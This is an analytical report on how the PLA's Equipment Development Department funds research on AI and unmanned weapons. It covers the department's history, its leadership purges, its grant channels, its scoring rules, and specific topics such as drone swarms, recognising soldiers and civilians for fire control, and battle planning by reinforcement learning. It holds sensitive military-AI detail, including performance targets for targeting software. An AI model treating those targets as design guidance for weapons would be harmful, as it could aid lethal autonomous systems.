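# How the PLA's Equipment Development Department funds research on intelligent and unmanned weapons

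## What is the Equipment Development Department, and what is equipment pre-research?

The Equipment Development Department (EDD, 装备发展部) oversees weapons research, development, testing and purchasing for the whole People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It is part of the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. The department also pays universities, private firms and defence conglomerates (the large state-owned groups that build China's weapons) to research equipment that does not exist yet. This work is called equipment pre-research (装备预先研究, or 装备预研 for short). Its topics include artificial intelligence and unmanned aircraft, vehicles, ships and submersibles.

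Writing about this research often uses two policy terms. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the military.

Outsiders know the programme mainly through notices that universities post for their own researchers. These notices leave out classified topics, so the public record reveals more about how the system works than about its size.

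### From the General Armament Department to the EDD

Before 2016 the Commission ran the PLA through four "general departments", which the Jamestown Foundation's *Assessment of PLA Leaders at the End of 2024* lists as General Staff, General Political, General Logistics and General Armament. The General Armament Department, founded in 1998, planned and bought equipment and ran test ranges and space launch centres. In the reforms of 2015-2016, Xi broke up all four departments and put fifteen smaller bodies, including the EDD, directly under the Commission.

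The EDD kept the old department's central work: equipment plans for the whole PLA, research and development, test and evaluation, and procurement management. The launch centres went to a new Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in 2024, and the old department's science and technology committee became a separate Commission body. The Army, which until then had no headquarters of its own, gained one with its own equipment department. Under the reformed system, the EDD manages equipment centrally, the services build up and maintain their own forces, and the regional theatre commands use these forces and their equipment in operations.

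The department also has duties largely unrelated to research grants. Its director is commander-in-chief of China's crewed space programme. The department sponsors a procurement website for the whole PLA and promotes arms exports.

The EDD has lower political standing than its predecessor, the General Armament Department, whose head sat on the Central Military Commission. The Jamestown Foundation records that the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022 both left the EDD director's post off the Commission.

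### Who runs it now

The last publicly known director is Xu Xueqiang, an air force general, who has almost certainly lost the job in practice. Saxena (2026), in *No One Left Behind*, traced his disappearance from public life to October 2025, when he missed a Party plenum. He then missed the send-off of the Shenzhou-21 crew, although he was commander-in-chief of the space programme. In late June 2026 he lost his seat in the national legislature. Reuters reported in *China strips generals ex financial regulator politburo member of lawmaker posts* that the official notice gave no reason. Beijing had not formally charged him then, but Saxena considers the loss of a seat the usual first step towards expulsion from the Party and a military prosecution.

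Both earlier directors have also been punished. Zhang Youxia led the General Armament Department and then the EDD until 2017, and rose to vice chairman of the Commission. The Party and the military expelled him in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Li Shangfu, who succeeded him at the EDD and later became defence minister, received a suspended death sentence in May 2026, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026).

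It is unclear who heads the department today, but it still operates in public. On 7 December 2026 it opened an exhibition area at the Zhuhai air show, where a desk advised private firms on taking part in weapons work and handling defence patents. The *Science and Technology Daily* article *中央军委装备发展部全面展示我军武器装备发展成就* (付, 2026) described the displays in some detail but did not mention a director.

An acting head would fit the wider pattern. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, looked at 52 key PLA posts in February and found 11 filled, 23 held by interim or acting officers and about 12 vacant, with no information on the rest. In August, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) still described many senior roles as apparently filled by acting or unconfirmed officers. Lin and colleagues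 judge that the purges have not significantly disrupted the PLA's normal work, but they base this mostly on exercises and patrols, and their data do not show whether research contracts have slowed.

### The US sanctions of 2018

In September 2018 the US State Department sanctioned the EDD and Li Shangfu, then its director, because the EDD had taken delivery of Su-35 fighter aircraft and equipment for the S-400 air defence system from Russia's state arms exporter. It acted under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, a 2017 US law that penalises significant dealings with Russia's arms industry. China had agreed both purchases before Li took over in 2017, but the deliveries that triggered the sanctions came afterwards.

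The measures barred the department from receiving US export licences and from making transactions under US financial jurisdiction. Li faced travel and financial sanctions, according to JURIST. AI played no part in the decision, so the sanctions are poor evidence about the department's AI research, but they confirm its role as the PLA's central buyer.

### From pre-research to purchase

A Chinese weapon, such as a hypothetical drone that can land itself on a moving warship using only a camera, passes through several stages. Pre-research comes before all the stages that most people would recognise as building a weapon.

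During pre-research, nobody has ordered such a drone. Research teams work on parts of it, such as software that recognises a deck or a controller that copes with gusts, and the same parts might later be used in a helicopter or a missile. The Navy then sets out what it needs, and specialists study whether industry can deliver it at an acceptable cost. Pre-research ends when the military authorities approve a specific model for development.

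Development follows, usually led by a defence conglomerate. Its engineers settle the overall design, then build and refine prototypes. The PLA tests these and, if they pass, certifies the design, which fixes what the factory may build. The PLA buys in quantity only after certification, and military representatives check the work at the factory.

Planners measure progress along this path by technology readiness level, a 1-to-9 scale that NASA devised and the Chinese military adapted. The table applies the scale to the ship-landing drone.

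| Level | What engineers have shown | The ship-landing drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle | A picture of a known pattern reveals where the camera is |
| 2 | A concept for using it | A sketch of a landing system that reads markings on the deck |
| 3 | The key function works in an experiment | Software finds the markings in recorded video |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | Camera and computer guide a small drone onto a tilting table |
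| 5 | The parts work in realistic conditions | The same equipment copes with wind, glare and spray on a pier |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A full-size test drone lands on a moving barge |
| 7 | A prototype works in real operating conditions | The drone lands on a warship at sea |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The production version passes the PLA's trials |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | Crews rely on it during deployments |

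The EDD's two main pre-research lines cover the lower part of this scale. The field fund (领域基金) pays for applied basic research at level 3 or below. The shared-technology programme (共用技术) pays for engineering work at levels 4 to 6 on technologies that many kinds of equipment use. Even the most advanced pre-research project therefore stops at about the point where the test drone lands on the barge, and the PLA may never order the weapon.

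A call for research on target recognition by drones shows that the department wants the technology and how much it will pay to mature it, but not that such a drone is in service or even in development. The readiness level also applies to the technology rather than the vehicle that carries it, so a drone that has flown for years at level 9 can carry navigation software that is still at level 3.

### Other funders of military AI research

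The EDD is one of several Chinese bodies that fund or carry out military AI research, and knowing who funds a project often reveals a good deal about its purpose.

The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission succeeded the committee that the General Armament Department lost in 2016. It answers to the Central Military Commission separately from the EDD, and it backs frontier projects and contests to find ideas that might upset existing ways of fighting. The Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies* quotes Liu Guozhi, a former director of the Science and Technology Commission: "if you don't disrupt, you'll be disrupted!" Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported in August that two successive heads had lost their places in the country's leading academies, without any official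 announcement.

The services have their own equipment departments, which handle technologies specific to one service, such as those for submarines or tanks, and manage much of the buying once the PLA has approved a weapon. These departments also hold contests. The Army's equipment department, for example, has run trials for unmanned ground vehicles, so a contest is not necessarily sponsored by the Science and Technology Commission.

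The Academy of Military Science mainly performs research. It has institutes working on AI and unmanned systems, and its scholars write some of the PLA's most authoritative texts on future war. Because it does both, it is easy to mistake for a body that sets research budgets.

Outsiders most often confuse the EDD with the remaining funder, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), a civilian government agency. Roughly, the EDD acts for the customer, the PLA, while SASTIND looks after the suppliers, including the universities that train their engineers. In July 2018, for example, SASTIND sent its *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects (2018)* to universities and research institutes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later published an English translation.

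SASTIND offered 17 "key tasks" and 24 more exploratory "incubation areas". Several concerned AI directly:

- methods for inference and decision-making in virtual battlefields that span several domains of war
- cloud-based recognition and tracking of targets by cooperating systems
- control methods that combine human and machine intelligence
- automated searches for weaknesses in firmware, the software built into devices

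AI was a prominent theme in SASTIND's defence engineering programme, but much of the rest had little to do with it. SASTIND also wanted better batteries, wearable power supplies, shock absorption modelled on animals, and a way to analyse the corrosion that bubbles cause on fast-moving vessels.

The grants were modest. Each key task received 3 million to 5 million yuan over two to three years, or about $430,000 to $710,000 at the exchange rate CSET used. Incubation projects received 1 million to 3 million yuan, and projects to support a university discipline received 500,000 to 1 million. The larger grants were meant to produce proof-of-concept prototypes or software, while the incubation grants were meant to produce theories and methods. Most of this work therefore falls near the bottom of the technology readiness scale.

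A civilian or private organisation could lead a project only if it had a partner that used, or might use, the result in the defence industry. SASTIND also told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research plans and use a single reporting channel, to avoid funding the same work twice. This rule makes sense only if SASTIND and the military fund research separately.

Even this unusually open document omitted the full performance targets for the key tasks, and civilian firms had to ask the responsible authorities for them. The published titles reveal much more about a project's subject than about the performance it had to achieve.

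### Why Western accounts merge them

Part of the confusion comes from repeated reorganisation. Until 1998, a single commission that answered to both the government and the military handled defence science and industry. That year's reform moved its military side into the new General Armament Department and left a civilian agency, which became SASTIND in 2008. The 2016 reform split the military side again. Older studies therefore describe bodies that no longer exist, and their successors have similar names in English.

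The funders also support the same recipients. A university's research office may post calls from the EDD, SASTIND and the Navy on the same web page, in nearly the same vocabulary, and all of them ultimately serve the PLA's needs. CSET's introduction to the SASTIND guidelines presents their topics as technologies that the PLA prioritises. This is reasonable because SASTIND's job is to support the military, but readers can easily mistake a budget set by this civilian agency for the PLA's own.

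Broad surveys add to the problem because they are not written to trace funding. The Government of Canada publication, written around 2018, moves within a few paragraphs from the Joint Staff Department's hopes for AI in command, to Liu's warning about disruption, to a 2017 test in which the electronics conglomerate CETC flew 119 drones as a swarm, a group that coordinates its own movements. The publication describes where Chinese military technology was heading, but it does not establish who paid for the swarm and gives no basis for attributing the funding to the EDD. The issuing body named on a call for proposals or contract is much better evidence of who funded the research than the research subject is.

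## How does the money reach universities, conglomerates and private firms?

Most of the pre-research money that outsiders can trace goes out through competitive calls. The EDD publishes a project guide (指南) that lists topics, each with performance targets and a budget ceiling. Research teams bid on individual topics, and a university laboratory can bid against a conglomerate's institute and a private firm for the same one.

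Outside these contests, the bidders have different jobs. The Chinese agency that oversees classified information at universities describes them as one of three parts of the defence innovation system, according to ASPI, an Australian defence think tank. The conglomerates, another part, take on large projects and turn research into equipment for sale.

### The main programmes and some side doors

The money flows mainly through the shared-technology programme and the field fund. A shared-technology project should produce a result that a later programme can use. The field fund supports earlier-stage research through general projects and more demanding key projects.

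Universities also tell their staff about quicker routes to funding. Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a list of funding sources, includes two posted on the procurement website that the EDD sponsors.

The Huiyan Action (慧眼行动, roughly "discerning eye") looks for existing inventions that the military could use. Private firms, universities and local state companies may apply, but only with work that has never been entered in a competition for equipment research funds. An idea that still needs development can receive up to 2 million yuan over at most two years. One that could be used in military equipment within one or two years can receive up to 10 million.

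Rapid support (快速支持) pays for unusual and risky ideas. The first stage provides 200,000 to 500,000 yuan for 6 to 12 months, mostly to people under 40, and successful projects can move on to a second stage worth 1 million to 2 million yuan. Officials do not audit the price or hold mid-term reviews, so small teams avoid much of the usual paperwork.

The same list includes a "technology field fund", which is easy to confuse with the EDD's field fund but belongs to the 173 Plan, a defence research scheme of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission. In the round that Nanchang described, only 19 of the fund's 403 research directions were in the open category. The EDD's ratio may be different, but the figure shows how small the visible part of a Chinese military research programme can be.

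### The joint funds

The Ministry of Education's joint fund offers universities some of the larger grants whose amounts are published. Southwest Jiaotong University has posted the blank application form for key projects, *装备预研教育部联合基金（重点）申请书*. Applicants request 5 million yuan for three years of work and mark the application "secret" (秘密), the lowest of China's three classification levels.

Applicants must define their concept and analyse the military need for it before they describe the research. They also list their recent pre-research projects, with supporting documents, and propose results specific enough for an assessor to check. The budget page looks more like part of a defence contract than an academic grant, with lines for profit and unforeseen costs and a 5% cap on management fees.

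The form does not name the EDD, and the evidence that the department is the ministry's military partner is circumstantial. The fund's title includes "equipment pre-research", the department's own term for this work. Grant numbers also support the link. *Quartz-enhanced photoacoustic spectroscopy employing pilot line manufactured custom tuning forks*, a paper on a laser technique for detecting gases, credits the ministry's fund with grant 6141A02022124. *A Fusion Algorithm of Object Detection and Tracking for Unmanned Surface Vehicles* credits the EDD's field fund with grant 61403120109. Both numbers begin with 614, which suggests a single numbering system, although at least one award from December 2023 has a number in a different style. This evidence makes the EDD the likely partner but does not show how much of the money comes from the department.

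The gas-detection paper also shows that some of this research is public and not wholly Chinese. One contributor, Frank Tittel, credited the US National Science Foundation for his own funding in the same paragraph that credits the Chinese pre-research fund.

Conglomerates have joint funds too. The best documented is a small one involving the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a major missile builder. Beijing Institute of Technology's 2019 application form has "Aerospace Science and Technology Fund" on the cover, but the tables inside are titled "equipment pre-research CASIC joint fund". Applicants could request 80,000 yuan for one year, about a sixtieth of a key grant from the ministry's fund.

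Even for that sum, applicants had to explain the military prospects of the work and promise defence technology reports with fixed titles and dates. They could not buy general-purpose instruments, and junior staff needed recommendations from two senior colleagues. The form limited the work to "internal" sensitivity, which is below "secret". A grant like this seems to let a missile builder cheaply test an idea or try working with a university team.

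In 2019 the electronics conglomerate CETC put 80 million yuan into a joint fund of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main civilian funder of basic research. The other corporate contributors were two oil companies, according to the foundation's call for proposals, *关于发布国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金2019年度项目指南的通告* (2019). The foundation runs the fund under its own civilian regulations, so CETC's contribution alone does not make it a military fund, and a paper that credits it is not evidence that the EDD funded the research.

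### How the department chooses projects

In April 2017, the EDD's Research and Ordering Bureau (科研订购局) issued detailed review rules, *“十三五”装备预研共用技术和领域基金项目立项评审工作规范*, for shared-technology and field-fund projects under the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020). The rules do not cover the joint funds, and later rounds may have used different rules.

Applicants deliver their proposals in person, and staff check the paperwork on the spot. They reject any proposal that exceeds the budget ceiling, has the wrong project number or comes from an organisation without the security clearance the topic requires. Unclassified topics require no clearance, so ordinary technology firms can compete for them.

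A single panel of seven experts then reads every proposal for a given topic without knowing who wrote it. No more than half of the panel may belong to the EDD's standing specialist groups. Each expert scores each proposal independently, out of 90. Officials drop the highest and lowest scores and average the other five, which protects an applicant from one hostile reviewer but not from two. The pass mark is 55.

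For general field-fund projects, the proposals that score highest in the blind review win. For key projects and the shared-technology programme, the blind review only produces a shortlist of at most twice as many proposals as there are awards.

The finalists present their work to the full expert group, usually 9 to 13 people, and answer questions. They see the list of experts beforehand and can object to as many as three, with reasons. The panel scores out of 100, because it can now also give up to 10 points for the team and its facilities. Officials then adjust the average:

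- 5 points more for a private firm
- 1 point more for every 5% that the bid is below the budget ceiling, up to 4 points
- 5 points less if someone other than the applicant presents without permission

To win, a proposal needs at least 60 points, a score within 20 points of the top score, and a high enough rank for one of the awards. The innovation score breaks ties. If only one organisation applied, its budget goes through a separate review, because there was no competition to push the price down.

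The bureau then publicly lists the selected candidates for seven days. It also supervises the review and handles any disputes, so under these rules an applicant who suspects the bureau of wrongdoing can complain only to the bureau itself.

### Innovation counts for more than military use

The two blind-review forms divide their 90 points as follows:

| Criterion | Shared-technology programme | Field fund |
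|---|---|---|
| Research goal | 5 | 5 |
| Feasibility of the approach | 25 | 25 |
| Innovation | 25 | 30 |
| Contribution to basic theory | – | 20 |
| Technical targets | 10 | – |
| Schedule | 5 | – |
| Results and how to check them | 10 | 5 |
| Prospects for military use | 10 | 5 |

Proposal scoring gives innovation two and a half times as much weight as military use in the shared-technology programme, and six times as much in the field fund. A field-fund proposal could in theory score nothing for military use and still receive 85 of 90 points.

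Through the project guide, the department largely decides what the research is for, and a proposal outside the guide's technical field scores zero overall. The reviewers mainly decide which team has the best idea for meeting a need the department has already identified.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose the EDD offers two awards of up to 2 million yuan each for a shared-technology topic. The amount is realistic. *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of unclassified topics in a related programme, sets the same limit for a project on controlling equipment by eye movement.

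One proposal receives blind scores of 62, 70, 72, 74, 75, 77 and 89. Dropping the lowest and highest scores gives an average of 73.6, a clear pass. With two awards available, up to four proposals can reach the panel. Three of the four finalists bid the full 2 million yuan, and the fourth, a private firm, bids 1.6 million.

| Finalist | Panel score | Bonus | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
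| First university | 88 | 0 | 88 | Wins |
| Conglomerate institute | 85 | 0 | 85 | Loses |
| Second university | 83 | 0 | 83 | Loses |
| Private firm | 78 | 5 + 4 | 87 | Wins |

The panel rated the private firm's proposal lowest, but the firm came second. It needed both bonuses to do so, since with only one it would have scored 82 or 83. The conglomerate institute could have kept its place by bidding 15% under the ceiling, which would have raised its score to 88.

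The bonuses therefore favour private firms and cheap bids, even over bids that the panel rates somewhat higher in quality. They do not apply to general field-fund projects, because no panel reviews those.

### Who wins in practice

The 2017 rules provide for a public notice of the selected candidates but not their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how often a bonus changes a result. Published papers give some information about individual grants. The number of the field-fund grant for unmanned surface vehicles is followed by the letters "BIT", presumably for Beijing Institute of Technology, and one contributor worked for the shipbuilding conglomerate CSSC. A single grant can evidently involve both a university and a conglomerate, but a few papers cannot show which kind of organisation wins most often.

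Better figures exist for purchasing, which comes after pre-research and has its own procedures. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded. The notices date from January 2023 to December 2024 and cover purchases ranging from drone simulators to logistics systems. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract.

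The researchers then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of organisation | Value of contracts with a published price | Average contract | Share of recorded bids that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

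State-owned companies received about 63% of this money. CETC alone won 90 contracts, and most of the other leading suppliers were also long established in the defence sector. Research institutions won 423 contracts. Almost half of these went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, which won 114.

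Firms that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but these were mostly small. The firms made up 243 of the 338 organisations, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Only one, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts.

McFaul and colleagues think the similar success rates challenge the idea that state-owned companies face little competition. The rates are weaker evidence than the contract counts, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so a private firm that regularly comes fifth would not appear.

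The study also provides only limited evidence about pre-research. It leaves out classified contracts, and some firms that report no state ownership may still have hidden ties to the state, so they may not count as "private firms" under the 2017 rules. It also cannot show whether the five-point bonus works, because it does not cover pre-research grants.

Even so, purchasing and research overlap. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a purchasing contract to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of unmanned submersibles. This work closely resembles a pre-research topic, which suggests that some universities sell the PLA similar work through both routes.

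### The corruption cases

Fair scoring depends on honest officials, and the department has a poor record in this respect. In July 2023 the EDD published a notice asking for tips about misconduct in equipment bidding since October 2017, close to when Li Shangfu became director. That September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Li, by then defence minister, was under investigation over equipment purchases.

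The Party expelled Li in June 2024, accusing him of taking and paying bribes and of damaging the political environment in the equipment sector. A court later gave him a suspended death sentence, so the case no longer rests only on press reports and Party discipline.

Less is settled about Li's predecessor, Zhang Youxia, whose expulsion was not a criminal verdict. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in January 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with an internal briefing, that investigators were examining his oversight of the procurement system and bribes for promotions within it.

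None of these findings or reports identifies a pre-research grant, a rigged expert review or an AI project. Purchasing is a more obvious target for bribery, because a production contract can be worth far more than a research grant. But the Research and Ordering Bureau, as its name suggests, handles both research and purchasing, so some officials who oversaw grants may also have worked on the purchases now under suspicion. No published case shows that the corruption spread from purchasing to grants.

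## Which AI and unmanned projects has it asked for?

A field-fund guide from August 2018 is one of the most detailed public records of what the EDD wants from AI research. It lists about 250 unclassified topics, from aircraft de-icing to quantum radar, with the number of awards on offer for each.

Most of the AI and unmanned work falls under two series of project numbers. Series 6140311 has six topics on drones, and series 6140312 has sixteen on AI and unmanned systems. If every award reached its ceiling, the 16 awards for drone topics would total 13 million yuan and the 49 for AI and unmanned systems would total 24.5 million yuan. The combined total would be 37.5 million yuan, or about $5.5 million at the time.

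All but one of the 22 topics are general projects capped at 500,000 yuan per award. That is modest even for Chinese defence research. The 173 Plan's technology fund pays up to 1 million yuan for a general project, according to Nanchang Hangkong University's list. The key tasks that SASTIND offered the same summer were worth several times as much, and SASTIND's guidelines list intelligent detection, recognition and autonomous control as the first of six themes.

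The two series are also a small part of the guide. The funding ceilings for all 250 or so topics add up to roughly 560 million yuan, and the 22 topics in these series account for about 7% of that. Materials and manufacturing account for about four times as much. The 7% is a slight underestimate of the share for AI and unmanned systems, because more than a dozen other topics also use machine learning or concern drones. One of them offers two teams up to 2 million yuan each to predict faults in new aircraft and their engines.

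The guide does not name its issuer, but the evidence for the EDD is strong. The guide divides its topics into general and key field-fund projects, as do the EDD's 2017 review rules. The EDD's field-fund grant for unmanned surface vehicles is also numbered 61403120109, immediately after a run of sensing topics in the guide numbered 61403120104 to 61403120108. The only mismatch is that a few topics outside the AI series have a target of readiness level 4, one level above the field fund's official limit.

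### Swarms receive the most money

The table groups the 22 topics by subject. The grouping is approximate, because several topics would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Topics | Awards | Combined ceiling (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarms and cooperation between machines | 8 | 24 | 17 million |
| Sensing and target recognition | 6 | 18 | 9 million |
| Planning and decisions | 4 | 12 | 6 million |
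| People working with machines | 2 | 5 | 2.5 million |
| Defence against drones | 1 | 3 | 1.5 million |
| Security of networked devices | 1 | 3 | 1.5 million |

Over a third of the swarm money is for the only key project, which is about flying in close formation. Drones that fly near one another disturb the surrounding air, which makes a tight formation hard to hold. Two teams could each receive up to 3 million yuan to model this effect and design controls for at least 15 drones.

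Fifteen is a small number compared with the 119 drones in CETC's swarm of the year before, so the difficulty lay mainly in flying close together and coping with losses. One topic requires software that can reorganise communications among at least 16 drones within half a second after the enemy destroys one or a link fails. Another requires a network of more than 64 drones that can re-form in under a minute. A third requires at least 20 vehicles of three or more kinds to work together and communicate between air and water.

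Some targets are loose. In a topic on controlling mixed groups of at least five unmanned systems, each system must stay within half a metre of its assigned position, but the group may take 30 minutes to get into formation. That would be far too slow in most combat, which suggests the work was at an early stage.

Other targets are more ambitious than the work the EDD requested. One topic describes launching at least 40 small drones from the air and recovering at least 20 of them within 20 minutes, with a success rate above 95%. Its 500,000 yuan could not pay for building and flying such a system. The EDD wanted two launch schemes and two recovery schemes, with simulations to show that they were feasible.

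### Recognising soldiers and civilians

Most of the sensing topics deal with conditions where cameras and other sensors work badly, such as night, fog, rain or deep water. The accuracy targets are moderate. Software for finding objects on a complex battlefield must be more than 70% accurate, and a group of unmanned submersibles must identify at least 80% of its targets.

In one topic, the department asks for a method that labels training images automatically, because collecting and labelling them by hand is slow. At least 85% of the labels must be right, so up to 15% of the examples the final system learns from could be mislabelled.

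Topic 61403120405 bears most directly on the use of force. It offers two teams up to 500,000 yuan each for software that recognises what people and vehicles are doing, for use in autonomous unmanned platforms and "intelligent" fire-control systems. The behaviours include shooting, throwing a grenade and aiming a tank's gun. The targets include soldiers, civilians, rioters, tanks and cars, and the suggested uses include reconnaissance, patrols, strikes and counter-terrorism.

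The software must recognise at least five kinds of behaviour within one second and with at least 80% accuracy. Its results go to a separate module that estimates the threat.

A system that is 80% accurate can produce many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose it monitors 1,000 people, of whom 10 are about to attack, and classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will flag 8 attackers and 198 harmless people, so about 96% of its warnings will be wrong.

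The guide's accuracy target is for early research, not a finished weapon. But it covers only overall accuracy, so a team could meet it with software that rarely misses attackers but often mistakes civilians for them, or with software that often misses attackers but rarely misidentifies civilians.

### Planning battles by trial and error

Topic 61403120205 covers the use of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, to plan military operations. Three teams could each receive up to 500,000 yuan for a demonstration system that drafts a commander's decisions before a battle and updates them during it. The system must accept data from exercises and real combat, and assess whether its plans are reasonable, including their choice of forces, ammunition and targets.

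The system must work out the state of the battlefield from incomplete information with more than 80% accuracy. Researchers can measure this in a simulation because they know the true position of every unit. Nobody has that information in a war, so a good score in the simulator is weak evidence of how well the system would perform against a real enemy.

A related topic is software that reconstructs the enemy's combat network and changing command strategy from battlefield data. The software must be more than 90% accurate in a moderately noisy environment and cope with missing and false data. The drone series has its own decision-making topic, which combines predictions of an opponent's intentions with game theory. It requires "real-time" assessment but sets no time limit.

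### Human control

Only one of the 22 topics, 61403120303, mentions systems with a "human in the loop", which usually means a person takes part in the machine's decisions. The topic covers the interface between people and unmanned combat platforms. It lists several uses for the results, including human-in-the-loop cooperation and remote control of unmanned platforms.

The targets concern how well the interface works. The system must recognise at least 90% of an operator's limb movements and send back a view of the distant battlefield, for example through virtual reality, with a delay below 20 milliseconds. The control software must also improve by learning on its own. The topic sets no requirement for when a person must approve an attack, how long that person has to decide, or what the platform does if it loses contact.

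In its topic on defence against small drones, the EDD faulted existing research for relying on human decisions to control interception and for using only one method at a time. It wanted software that learns to combine radio jamming, lasers and nets. The software had to produce a plan within five seconds and succeed in at least 80% of interceptions in typical scenarios.

The same software must recommend at least five plans for a given scenario. This suggests a person might still choose among them, although the topic does not require it. Stopping a small drone with a net is also different from firing at people, so the wording is weak evidence about the PLA's view of autonomous weapons in general.

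In the open guide, the EDD set researchers numerical targets for speed and accuracy but none for human control. This does not prove that the department wants weapons without human control, because rules on who may authorise an attack could be in classified documents or be added later in development, when engineers design a complete weapon.

### Reliability and testing

The 22 topics contain little about testing. Teams mostly deliver reports, papers, patents or software, and many can meet their targets in simulation. None of the target-recognition topics requires a test against an enemy who deliberately tries to fool the software, although camouflage and decoys are common in war.

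Reliability gets more attention elsewhere in the guide. One topic is how to measure the reliability of a whole swarm, whose tasks and functions change during a mission. The guide offers two to four awards of up to 500,000 yuan for this work and requires methods that combine analysis, simulation and tests. Under another topic, it offers four awards for ways to judge whether a military simulation is credible, which matters a lot if simulation is the main evidence that a system works.

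Some topics require physical trials. One, on navigation by camera, requires a small drone to fly at high speed, avoid more than 95% of obstacles and determine its position to within half a metre. This trial is closer to how the equipment might be used, but it tests navigation, not decisions about using force.

### The 2022 list

*2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）* covers a different field, shared information systems. It lists 66 open topics, mostly in computing and electronics that many kinds of equipment could use. The funding ceilings total 303.2 million yuan (about $45 million) for 67 awards. The average ceiling, about 4.5 million yuan per award, is nearly eight times that of the 22 AI and unmanned topics of 2018. The target for most topics is readiness level 4 or 5.

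AI plays a central part in only about five of these topics, worth 39.5 million yuan, or 13% of the total. Half of that is for one processor:

| Topic | Ceiling (yuan) | What the team must produce |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processor | 20 million | A 3 GHz chip for data centres, with added functions for AI |
| Chip that computes inside its memory | 7 million | A chip that saves power on long watches and speeds up for a strike |
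| Shared language for people and machines | 5 million | Software that describes a drone's video in words |
| Inspection of electronic components | 4.5 million | Software that finds defects in images of components |
| Chip logic with more than two values | 3 million | Low-power circuits for neural networks in soldiers' equipment |

The processor could receive more than half as much funding as all 22 topics of 2018 combined. Its designers must use an advanced chip factory in China, a condition that also appears in other chip topics.

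The video project is for times when jamming leaves too little bandwidth to send pictures. The software must detect at least 85% of objects correctly and send a description instead of the pictures. This could keep an operator informed, but without the pictures the operator cannot check whether the software has mistaken a civilian car for a military one.

The component-inspection software must be at least 99% accurate, and five defence firms must try it out. The 2018 accuracy requirement for recognising behaviour was only 80%. The higher figure makes sense because defects in factory images are much easier to define than hostile intent, and because the inspection project is at a later stage.

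The video project is one of seven on equipment for soldiers and command posts, worth 23.2 million yuan in total. The others include eye control, a headset that turns lip movements into speech, and a helmet that combines several kinds of night vision. All seven teams must help test their work as part of project 31511060401, which is meant to combine the equipment but is missing from the open list.

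The two documents cannot show that the PLA moved from swarms to chips between 2018 and 2022, because they differ in scope. The 2018 guide covers early-stage research in many fields, while the 2022 list covers later-stage work in one broad field. Swarm projects from 2022 could be in another list or in a classified one. Identifying a shift would require lists from the same programme and field for both years.

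The 2022 list is also harder to attribute, because it does not name an issuer and no paper links its numbers to the EDD. The EDD is the most likely issuer, since the title calls the work equipment pre-research and the readiness levels match those of the shared-technology programme. However, another military body could use the same terms.

### A call from 2025

More recently, the 群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, a national key laboratory for swarm coordination and autonomy, issued a call for its 2025 open fund. It lists nine topics with ceilings of 200,000 to 250,000 yuan each, or 1.9 million yuan in total. The EDD does not appear in the call, so this is evidence of continuing military interest in the subject but not of the department's own spending.

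Many of the problems resemble those from 2018, but the emphasis is on ground vehicles and on communications under electronic attack. One topic is reinforcement learning that lets a group of robots adapt when jamming cuts its bandwidth. Another is a large vision model that finds drivable ground by day and night, compressed to run on an unmanned vehicle. The laboratory also wants navigation in snow without satellites and better predictions of events in a city.

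One of the call's four themes is cooperation between manned and unmanned systems. The only topic under that theme is about starting up an unmanned swarm within seconds, not about human control.

### How much does the PLA spend on AI?

None of these lists shows how much the PLA spends on AI overall. The best-known estimate, now several years old, comes from the CSET study *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). The study found that AI accounted for 1.9% of the equipment contracts in its sample of public purchasing records from 2020. It applied that share to the PLA's equipment spending to estimate a minimum of about $1.6 billion a year. This assumes that AI's share of secret purchases is similar to its share of public ones, which outsiders cannot check.

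The 2018 awards total about $5.5 million, roughly a third of 1% of that sum. This ratio doesn't show how the PLA's spending on AI research compares with its spending on AI purchases, because the awards come from two series in one guide, while the estimate covers a whole year of purchases, including secret ones.

The newer total from McFaul and colleagues is $535.5 million over 2023 and 2024, or about $268 million a year. It covers only open contracts with a published price, so the lower number is not evidence that spending has fallen since 2020.

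## Does the funding follow from doctrine and the 2017 AI plan?

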